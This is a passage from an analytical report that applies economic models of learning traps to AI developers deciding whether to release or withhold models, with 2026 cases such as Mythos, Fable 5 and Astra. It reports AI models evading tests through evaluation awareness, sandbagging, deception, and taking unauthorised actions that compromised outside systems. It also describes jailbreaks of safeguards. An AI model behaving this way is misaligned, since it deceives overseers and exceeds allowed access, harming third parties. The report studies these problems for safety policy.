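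Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when a learner samples a disliked option less often instead of giving it up entirely. The paper also proves that most learners who follow Bayes' rule end up underestimating an option's value. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, show that when two options are worth the same on average, even a rational learner with foresight comes to prefer the one that starts well and declines over the one that starts badly and improves with practice.

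### When optimism goes uncorrected

An overly optimistic learner corrects its beliefs only if it sees the harm soon enough. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, compare two kinds of trial. In the first, the only possible news is a success, so the learner loses confidence while it waits and stops unless a success arrives. In the second, the only possible news is harm, so the learner gains confidence as long as none occurs and continues until it does.

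Suppose a product earns its maker 1 per period. If it is dangerous, it also causes an accident costing 200 about once in 100 periods. A maker that thinks there is a 40% chance the product is dangerous expects to gain 0.2 per period, so it goes ahead. A dangerous product has a 61% chance of getting through 50 periods without an accident, in which case the maker's estimate of the chance of danger falls from 40% to 29%. The maker's mistake is corrected only when an accident happens, which takes 100 periods on average.

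Hidden harm is worse. If the maker notices only one accident in ten, it will notice its first after an average of 1,000 periods and ten accidents. By then the product will have earned 1,000 and caused 2,000 in damage. Erring towards trials works well for restaurants and prices but would be a poor policy here.

### Why competing lenders don't experiment

A loss limit keeps Bank L from running a trial. In the credit market that Gaballo and Marimon (2021) model in *Breaking the spell with credit-easing*, lenders are allowed to run one but have no reason to.

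A borrower in this model takes a loan at interest rate R and then chooses a project. A risky project earns a return y with probability α, and otherwise only recovers the money invested. A safe project always earns y but costs the borrower an extra k. The borrower pays interest only if the project succeeds. A high rate takes most of the reward for success, which leaves the borrower little reason to pay for safety. The borrower chooses the safe project only if

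R ≤ y − k / (1 − α)

In Gaballo and Marimon's numerical example, y is 3%, k is 0.5% and α falls from 90% to 55% at the start of the crisis. The highest rate at which borrowers would choose safe projects is then 1.89%. But lenders can't observe k. They believe there is a 93% chance that k is 1.5%, in which case borrowers would choose risky projects at any positive rate.

The model's formulas imply that lenders respond to the crisis by raising their rate from 2.16% to 2.38%. If they knew k, they would cut it to 1.82%, and the combined gain to borrower and lender from each loan would be twice as large. At 2.38%, borrowers choose risky projects, and 45% of those projects fail, which is the rate the lenders expect.

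If a lender made a small cut in its rate, to 2.2%, borrowers would still choose risky projects, so the lender would earn less and learn nothing about k. Bank L could learn from a very small loan, but these lenders can learn only from a large change in the rate.

Such a change looks like a bad bet, because after the cost of funds a lender earns 0.51% on each loan now and expects only 0.26% at the lower rate. On these figures, and ignoring any change in the number of applicants, a lender with a δ above about 0.88 would still try the lower rate if it could keep the discovery to itself. But its rivals would see the result and copy it, and competition would bring profits back to zero.

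How far competition removes the incentive to experiment depends on how fast rivals react. Gaballo and Marimon's *Breaking the Spell with Credit-Easing* (2016) concludes that even an infinitely patient lender would expect to lose by experimenting. The 2021 version of the paper says only that competition probably reduces the incentive, and allows for a temporary gain when rivals learn slowly. In the safe-or-new example, if rivals eliminated the learner's gain after one period, the learner would need a δ above one half, instead of one third, to justify experimenting. If they eliminated it immediately, no amount of patience would be enough.

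Lenders may also wait for each other. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a success-only case in which everyone sees everyone else's results. A group of any size then experiments no more in total than one learner would alone, and takes longer to do it.

Gaballo and Marimon show that a government with the same pessimistic beliefs as the lenders would still subsidise the low rate, however unlikely it thought success was, because it also counts the gains to borrowers. This result depends on a failed trial causing society no net loss. In the model, a risky project produces the same total at any interest rate, so a failure only shifts money from one party to another. That wouldn't be true of a trial that could cause irreversible harm.

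Gaballo and Marimon's evidence comes from the Term Asset-Backed Securities Lending Facility, a 2009 programme in which the US Federal Reserve protected buyers of new loan-backed securities against losses. The market recovered, and by May 2011 the Federal Reserve had had no credit losses on the programme. Gaballo and Marimon collected data on car-loan securities from nine companies. Before the programme, losses were smaller when risk premiums were higher, so lenders had good reason to think that cutting rates would be costly. Afterwards, losses were smaller when premiums were lower. That reversal fits the model, but the government took many other emergency measures at the same time, and Gaballo and Marimon accept that the effects of all these measures are hard to separate.

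### When the learner's model is wrong

In all of these examples, the truth is among the possibilities that the learner considers. Suppose instead that both of the demand lines the seller considers are wrong. The true chance of a sale is 2 − 1.5p, so every customer would buy at a price of 0.67 and half would buy at 1. The seller charges 1 and sells to half its customers, as both of its lines predict. It could earn a third more at 0.67, but its sales give it no reason to suspect that both lines are wrong.

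Formenti's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), studies players who suspect they are in this position. They have a set of models they can defend, but they fear that none is right. So they judge each action partly by how badly it could turn out under other models, giving less weight to models further from their own.

Such caution could deepen the trap. Suppose the learner in the safe-or-new example doesn't know whether the chance of success is 20% or 60%, and judges the trial by the lower figure. It would then experiment only if δ were above 0.75, compared with one third when it was sure the chance was 40%. Gaballo and Marimon similarly note that aversion to risk or ambiguity can widen the range of beliefs that sustain a credit crisis.

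Formenti finds that this doesn't hold in general once players distrust all their models, because more caution can then remove a self-confirming outcome as well as create one. A plausible reason is that a player who also doubts its understanding of the familiar option may come to see that option as dangerous and move away from it. The expected pattern holds again under two added assumptions, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs. Better feedback has a more predictable effect in Formenti's model, because it leaves fewer outcomes in which a mistaken belief can persist.

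## Which assumptions of the lending model fit an AI developer?

The subprime trap arises because Bank L can learn about group B only by lending to it. An AI developer is in a similar position in some ways, but few of the lending model's assumptions apply to it unchanged. The table matches each part of the model with its nearest counterpart in AI development.

| Lending model | AI developer | Main difference |
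|---|---|---|
| Bank L | The developer | The developer can run tests before it decides |
| Group B | A model class | The developer builds the models and can make them safer |
| Loan | General release | The developer can't call back published weights |
| Repayment or default | Observed harm, or its absence | Severe harm is rare and hard to trace |
| Value-at-Risk constraint | Release threshold | Developers seldom state a number, and they can revise the rule |
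| Bank H | A rival that releases similar models | The developer can study the rival's model |
| Subsidy | Outside cover for the cost of finding out | Money doesn't lower the chance that a release harms people |

The subsidy fits an AI developer least well. Bouyamourn and Tolbert describe it as compensation for the cost of exploration. The bank's limit is a sum of money, so a payment makes the bank less likely to breach it. A release threshold limits the chance of harm, and paying the developer doesn't change that chance. Outside money could still pay for more tests, better safeguards or a small trial.

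Bank L also knows that lending to group B would be profitable on average. A developer can't be sure that releasing a class of models it fears would do more good than harm on average, because one rare catastrophe could outweigh all the benefits.

### Where the evidence comes from

The assumption that evidence comes only from one's own releases is false for AI developers. Their safety policies commonly call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not released. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level. OpenAI therefore revised its estimate of Astra's capability without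 releasing the model, although the revision was upward.

The assumption holds better for the part of the risk that depends on the public. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. Tests of a safeguarded model therefore give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do with it.

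Bouyamourn and Tolbert's paper includes an extension that resembles restricted access. Bank L lends to members of group B with complete credit files and refuses those with incomplete ones. It learns how much returns vary among the borrowers it accepts, but this gives it no information about the rest, who stay in the trap. A developer that serves only vetted users similarly lacks evidence about unvetted ones. In the extension, however, the two sets of borrowers have the same average return. Unvetted users of an AI model probably include more people who want to do harm, so refusing to serve them may well be right.

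Testing also carries some danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warns that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. If a developer decided that even testing a model class was too dangerous, it would be much closer to Bank L's position.

### How often outcomes arrive

Bank L sees a return on every loan by the end of the period and knows which group each return came from. It can also learn about extreme returns from ordinary ones, because the lending model assumes that returns follow a bell curve. If most returns lie close to the average, very bad periods must be rare. AI harms follow no such known curve, so a developer can learn little from a year of minor chatbot mistakes about the chance that somebody will use the chatbot to start an epidemic.

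The assumption does fit failures that are rare per query but likely to occur across many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model often handles orders of magnitude more queries after release than in tests. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, 1,000 test queries have about a 0.1% chance of producing it, while ten million queries after release would produce about ten cases.

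The rarer the harm, the more clean tests a regulator needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator that starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It needs at least 915 clean tests at a harm rate of one in 100, 9,204 at one in 1,000 and 92,097 at one in 10,000. These figures match the number of tests needed to tell a model with the stated harm rate from one with half that rate. Telling it from a model that never causes harm would take about half as many.

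The developer must also be able to trace harm to its model. Bengio and colleagues found that this is already difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) predicts that it will become harder if models keep learning while people use them, because the cause could lie in the original training, the later learning or both.

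### Whether the risk limit comes before any gain

Bank L considers profit only among the options that meet its loss limit. Similarly, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

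However, "sufficiently minimized" does not set a numerical limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal the company is still working towards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal obligations, comes closer to a loss limit. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as a scenario in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition gives the size of a loss, but a Value-at-Risk constraint also needs a maximum acceptable probability of exceeding it.

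Developers can also change their limits. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first assess whether doing so meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic has moved further from a fixed limit. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and its case may rest partly on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

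If a developer weighs costs in this way, its threshold depends on them. Under the rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a developer releases a model when

P(dangerous) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

If an unsafe release would do 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, the threshold is 5%. If a rival's release then makes delay more harmful and the ratio falls to 4, the threshold rises to 20%. A developer with an estimate of 15% would now release the model without having learned anything new about it. Bank L's ceiling is fixed, so it keeps rejecting a borrower unless its estimate of the risk falls. The assumption of a fixed ceiling therefore fits OpenAI's stated rule fairly well and Anthropic's current policy poorly.

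### Who bears the losses

Bank L pays for its own bad loans, but much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who had no part in the decision to build or release it. This can happen even before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's models got past their controls and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

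A developer that ignored other people's losses would release models too readily, so it would be less likely than a bank to get stuck being too cautious. But it might also ignore public benefits that it can't charge for, which would make it too reluctant to release models. The lending model leaves out both effects, so it can't show which is larger.

### A risk that changes

The true variance of group B's returns never changes in the lending model, so old evidence stays valid. The risk from an AI model can change even if its weights stay the same, because attackers learn new methods and defenders fix weaknesses. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its protections against chemical and biological misuse will always be adequate when it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

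The model itself could also change. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers currently freeze a model before they evaluate it, so testers examine the same model that people later use. A model that kept learning from its users could come to differ from the one that was tested. For example, many people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, and the model might learn from them to refuse less often. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale.

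A developer can also reduce the risk on purpose, whereas Bank L can only accept or reject the borrowers who apply. Bowen and colleagues argue that a model with dangerous capabilities may be safe to offer through restricted hosted access if it consistently refuses dangerous requests, although publishing its weights would clearly be unsafe. A developer that strengthened its safeguards until the estimated risk fell below the threshold would escape a trap even if its original estimate was correct.

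The risk of a model class can fall over time, so a sound decision to withhold it can later become mistaken. A developer that doesn't reassess the risk could then end up in a learning trap that didn't exist when it made the decision.

### The feared models may really be dangerous

Bank L's refusal is a mistake only because Bouyamourn and Tolbert assume that group B is creditworthy. The assumption suits their purpose of explaining how creditworthy people can be shut out of mainstream credit. Nobody can similarly assume that a class of AI models is safe, because the developer is still trying to establish whether it is.

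Without that assumption, the lending model gives no reason to think the learner is wrong. More evidence may confirm the fear, as it did for Astra's capabilities. The analogy therefore doesn't show that developers who withhold models are probably too pessimistic.

The case for a subsidy depends on the same assumption. If a model class is dangerous, the subsidy would fund trial releases that cause harm, and the worst harm might come before the developer had learned enough to stop. The developer can't undo the release of a dangerous model's weights, whereas a bank that makes a few bad loans loses some money and can refuse the next applicants.

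### When even the best result isn't good enough

A developer that can test its models without releasing them is trapped only if even the best possible test result would leave its risk estimate above the release threshold. It will then withhold the model class whatever its tests show, which is a learning trap if the class is safe.

Let p be the developer's prior probability that the class is dangerous, and t its release threshold. Let d be the chance that a dangerous class would produce the best available result, and s the chance that a safe one would. By Bayes' rule, the developer is trapped when

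(p / (1 − p)) × (d / s) > t / (1 − t)

The left side is the odds of danger after the best result, and the right side is the odds at the threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks a model has a 50% probability of being dangerous and will release it only if that probability falls to 5% or lower. Its only test passes 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the probability to about 30% (0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95)), and a failure raises it to about 92%, so the developer won't release the model after either result.

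Unlike Bank L, this developer has learned something from its test. But no result could have changed its decision, so it would have no reason to run the test if its only purpose were to decide whether to release the model. It might then skip the test and stop learning entirely, as the bank does. In practice, developers also test models to protect their own systems and improve their safeguards, so they have reasons to continue.

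Further tests help only if they add new information. Tests are independent here if, among dangerous models and among safe ones, passing one test doesn't make a model more likely to pass another. If the tests all share one blind spot, a model that passes one will pass the rest.

| Tests passed | Probability of danger, independent tests | Probability of danger, one shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
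| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | 3% | 30% |

Four independent passes are enough for release, but if all four share a blind spot, the last three don't change the developer's estimate. A developer with a starting estimate of 10% would need only one pass, and one that started at 90% would need six independent passes.

A developer can be in a learning trap and still be making the right decision given its evidence. If its estimate of the risk stays at 30% and its probabilities are well calibrated, 70% of the models it withholds at that estimate are safe. But a 5% threshold for withholding implies that an unsafe release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of 5.7 (0.3 × 19), compared with 0.7 for withholding it.

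### Tests that fail together

Real tests probably fall between full independence and a completely shared blind spot. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) observes that a flaw that gets past one benchmark tends to get past similar ones, and that a good model that fails one check tends to fail related checks. The paper analyses these correlations with a statistical model also used to calculate credit risk in loan portfolios.

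In that analysis, a developer that requires a pass on every test can bring the share of acceptable models among those it clears as close to 100% as it likes by adding tests. But the chance that a good model passes them all then falls towards zero. In the earlier example, a safe model has an 81% chance of passing four independent tests but only a 36% chance of passing 20. If the developer weighed all the results instead of requiring a perfect record, a model with one failure would need seven independent passes to get below 5%. A developer can therefore withhold safe models because it runs too many tests or too few.

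The problem is worse if some dangerous models can pass every test. Suppose one in ten can. Even if the tests caught all the others and safe models always passed, the probability that a model passing every test was dangerous could not fall below about 9% (0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1)), however many tests with the same weakness the developer added. To reach the 5% threshold, the developer would need a set of tests that no more than about one in 19 dangerous models could pass in full.

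Evaluation awareness could create a blind spot of this kind. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a simple argument for safety. The argument assumes even odds that an AI is misaligned, or pursues goals its developer did not intend, and that a misaligned AI would misbehave at random on 1% of tasks. By the paper's formula, passing roughly 1,000 tests without a failure would lower the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. But the calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests and in use. If a misaligned AI could recognise the tests and behave well throughout, passing all 1,000 would leave the odds roughly even.

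Tests can miss a model's failures even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calculates a model's risk in use as a weighted average of its expected harm with and without some condition. Suppose the condition arises in 1% of real use but never in tests, and the model causes harm in half of those cases. About 0.5% of real use would be harmful, and the tests would never reveal it.

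The safeguards that a release decision depends on can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many ways of failing are common to several of them, although the techniques also differ notably. Testing each protection separately doesn't solve this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that component tests give no advantage over testing the whole system when the system fails only if every component fails and nothing is known about how those failures are related.

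A developer whose tests share a blind spot needs a different kind of test. Suppose the developer that was stuck at a 30% probability of danger adds a test that works in an unrelated way, which 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones pass. A pass would lower that probability to about 4%, and the developer could release the model. The four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* could be a source of such tests if their methods differ enough from OpenAI's own.

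Releasing a model would not necessarily teach the developer more, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about tail risk. Whether a developer is trapped therefore depends on how informative and independent its tests are, as well as on whether it releases the model.

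## Have developers that withheld models stopped learning about them?

Developers that withheld models in 2026 kept testing them, and much of what they learned increased their concern. When they later widened access, it was usually because they had built better safeguards or trained another model. They seldom said the first model had proved less dangerous than they feared. The closest example of the learning trap is the question of whether current models can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out, and it was still unsure in September 2026.

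In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released successively larger versions over the following months and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The smaller versions served as trials, like the small loans that would have let Bank L learn without breaking its limit.

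### Claude Mythos Preview under restricted access

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case, because the company published its reasons at most steps.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access to Mythos Preview for selected partners, for cyber defence only |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and vetted partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
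| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an extra safeguard |
| 1 September | The public gets Fable 5.1, whose safeguards intervene less often |

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes this as the company's first such review, meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help attackers as well as defenders, so it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software.

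Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold the model. The decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic concluded overall that catastrophic risks remained low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even after a general release. It withheld the model because of a judgement about cyberattacks, for which it had published no numerical limit. Unlike with Bank L, outsiders therefore can't work out what test result would have changed the decision.

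Testing continued while the model was withheld. Outside groups, including government organisations, examined it for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks. In Anthropic's virology trial, which used a difficult but already published virus, people did better with the model than with earlier ones. In another trial, biology PhD graduates tried to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model helped people who already had expertise more than it replaced expertise.

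Some of the evidence was getting weaker, though. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many tests with objective answers, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. The company also wrote that, late in its evaluation, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

Anthropic lost at least one source of evidence by withholding Mythos Preview. It normally pays outsiders to look for ways around its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it studies real attempts at misuse. It said that for Mythos Preview, both efforts would rely on generally available models. This is the lending problem on a small scale, since a developer can see how the public misuses a model only if the public has access to it.

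### What changed before the public release

Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards had become strong enough for a general release. It had not come to see the class as safer, and wrote in the same post that Mythos-class models "present significant risks". Fable 5 was a new model, so Anthropic never reversed its decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

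The main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and responses for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, for example, a less capable model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

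Anthropic's estimate of the biological risk had gone up. With earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and accepted that this would frustrate many legitimate users.

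Tests of these safeguards were encouraging but inconclusive. Outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. If attackers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of effort, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of three per 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

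A lender can do something similar by asking for collateral. It might start lending to a group it distrusts if borrowers pledge their cars. If they repay, the lender learns that secured loans to this group are profitable, but not how unsecured loans would have gone. Similarly, Anthropic could learn a good deal from Fable 5 about a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, but much less about what would happen without them.

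### The government's suspension of Fable 5

Public use produced new information within days. By 10 June, Anthropic had walked back hidden limits on Fable 5's capabilities after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

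The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

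Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested how much the report revealed about Fable 5 in particular. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. The report was therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had seen the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

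The report did show that the Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards, even though testers inside and outside Anthropic had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). They approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026) also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

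The government kept the model from the public for 18 days, but its testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards, so its pessimism was not self-confirming. It's less clear what changed officials' minds. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which technical or policy changes met the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreigners. Officials may have lowered their estimate of the original danger because they decided the reported jailbreak was minor, or they may have judged it serious and accepted the new classifier as a repair, without lowering that estimate.

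The episode also led Anthropic to promise officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Axios reported that in the same weeks OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

### Looser safeguards in September

Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's programming tool should expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch.

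Better classifiers account for only part of the change in cybersecurity, because Anthropic also changed the rules. In June the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. By September Anthropic allowed everyone to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write programs that exploit them.

When Anthropic blocks a request, it doesn't find out what the user would have done with Fable's answer, just as a bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the borrower would have repaid. But Anthropic can still examine the request. When it launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to find and reduce false alarms. A bank could find its mistaken rejections by rereading the applications if they alone showed which borrowers were creditworthy.

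Developers that withhold models do sometimes stop learning about them. Safeguards have loosened most for plainly harmless requests, such as a question about an antibiotic's side effects. But a request about advanced virology may be worded the same way whether it comes from a vaccine developer or an attacker, and Fable 5.1 still sends queries about life-science research to a weaker model. Vetted scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1 instead, so Anthropic will get some evidence about professional use, but not about what the unvetted majority would do.

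Over the same months, Anthropic also kept learning about the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model. It rated that risk "very low" in April, then raised it to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Earlier Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems in those tests, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

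The same incidents briefly interrupted the testing. TechSpot reports that Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and restarted them after adding more containment and monitoring. OpenAI also paused some work on models after its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. During those pauses the companies came closer to Bank L's position, because the danger they needed to measure had led them to stop measuring it. Anthropic responded by making its tests safer, which Bank L cannot do in the lending model.

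### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, as Ray reported, because of the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

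A developer can study faults like these without releasing the model. They appear when the model does tasks, no matter who assigns them, so in-house tests can reveal the faults and show whether a later version has improved. OpenAI's results were bad, and evaluation awareness gives little reason to doubt them, because a model that recognizes a test is more likely to hide its faults than to show them.

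In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). The release doesn't mean the company had changed its mind about GPT-6.1. Once a developer has a better model, it has little reason to retest the one it rejected, so it may never find out if the original results were a false alarm. That mistake would do little harm if the successor arrived soon and did the same work. It would be serious only if OpenAI had extended its verdict to all such models and stopped building them, which it did not.

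Google released Gemini 4 Argon in short phases. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describing it as "rolling out soon". Cybersecurity defenders got it first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). On 13 October, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

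Thirteen days is enough time for defenders to repair some of the flaws a model can find, but hardly enough to learn how the public would misuse it. Google had announced a wider release from the start, so the delay looks more like a head start for defenders than a decision that depended on their reports.

Google kept examining the model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers tests for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks, independent outside testing, and monitoring after launch. It also discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the weapons tests. One of its headline findings is that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google therefore gave access to Argon in stages and tested it before and after doing so, with little sign that a belief about the model's risk had stopped it from gathering evidence.

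### When a developer can't rule out a danger

A developer sometimes acts on a danger that it has not confirmed but cannot rule out. Its next steps determine whether it learns if the danger is real. OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability, but its next round of tests resolved the doubt.

Anthropic's uncertainty about biological weapons has lasted much longer. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later explained that, because test scores were rising, it could "no longer confidently rule out" the model giving serious help to people with a basic scientific education. At the time it called activating ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg of the research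 institute Epoch AI quote that description in an article on whether such evaluations measure the real danger.

Eleven months later, in the system card for Mythos Preview, the company still found it hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, which it now calls CB-1. In September 2026 it wrote that this was difficult to determine "with full confidence" for Mythos 5.1. It took precautions with Mythos 5.1 partly because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities without being sure that they did.

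That is close to a self-confirming belief, but Anthropic had other evidence. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged about 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, and judged in the same document's summary that they do. Even if the fear was excessive for Opus 4, it may well be justified for Mythos 5.1.

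These scores measure how well a model answers questions, which is still different from working in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop another of its automated tests because it doubts that the results are a good guide to whether a design would work biologically. The human-run tests it reported for Mythos 5.1 were ratings by red-teamers and a planning exercise in which biologists worked with specialists in using AI. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without a model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model added.

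Anthropic's procedures also allow it to leave open whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on that question. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, because their results are unlikely to change its assessment. Its policy used to require a decision on which safety level each model needed. The version it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, although Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds.

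### Why safeguards can end the search

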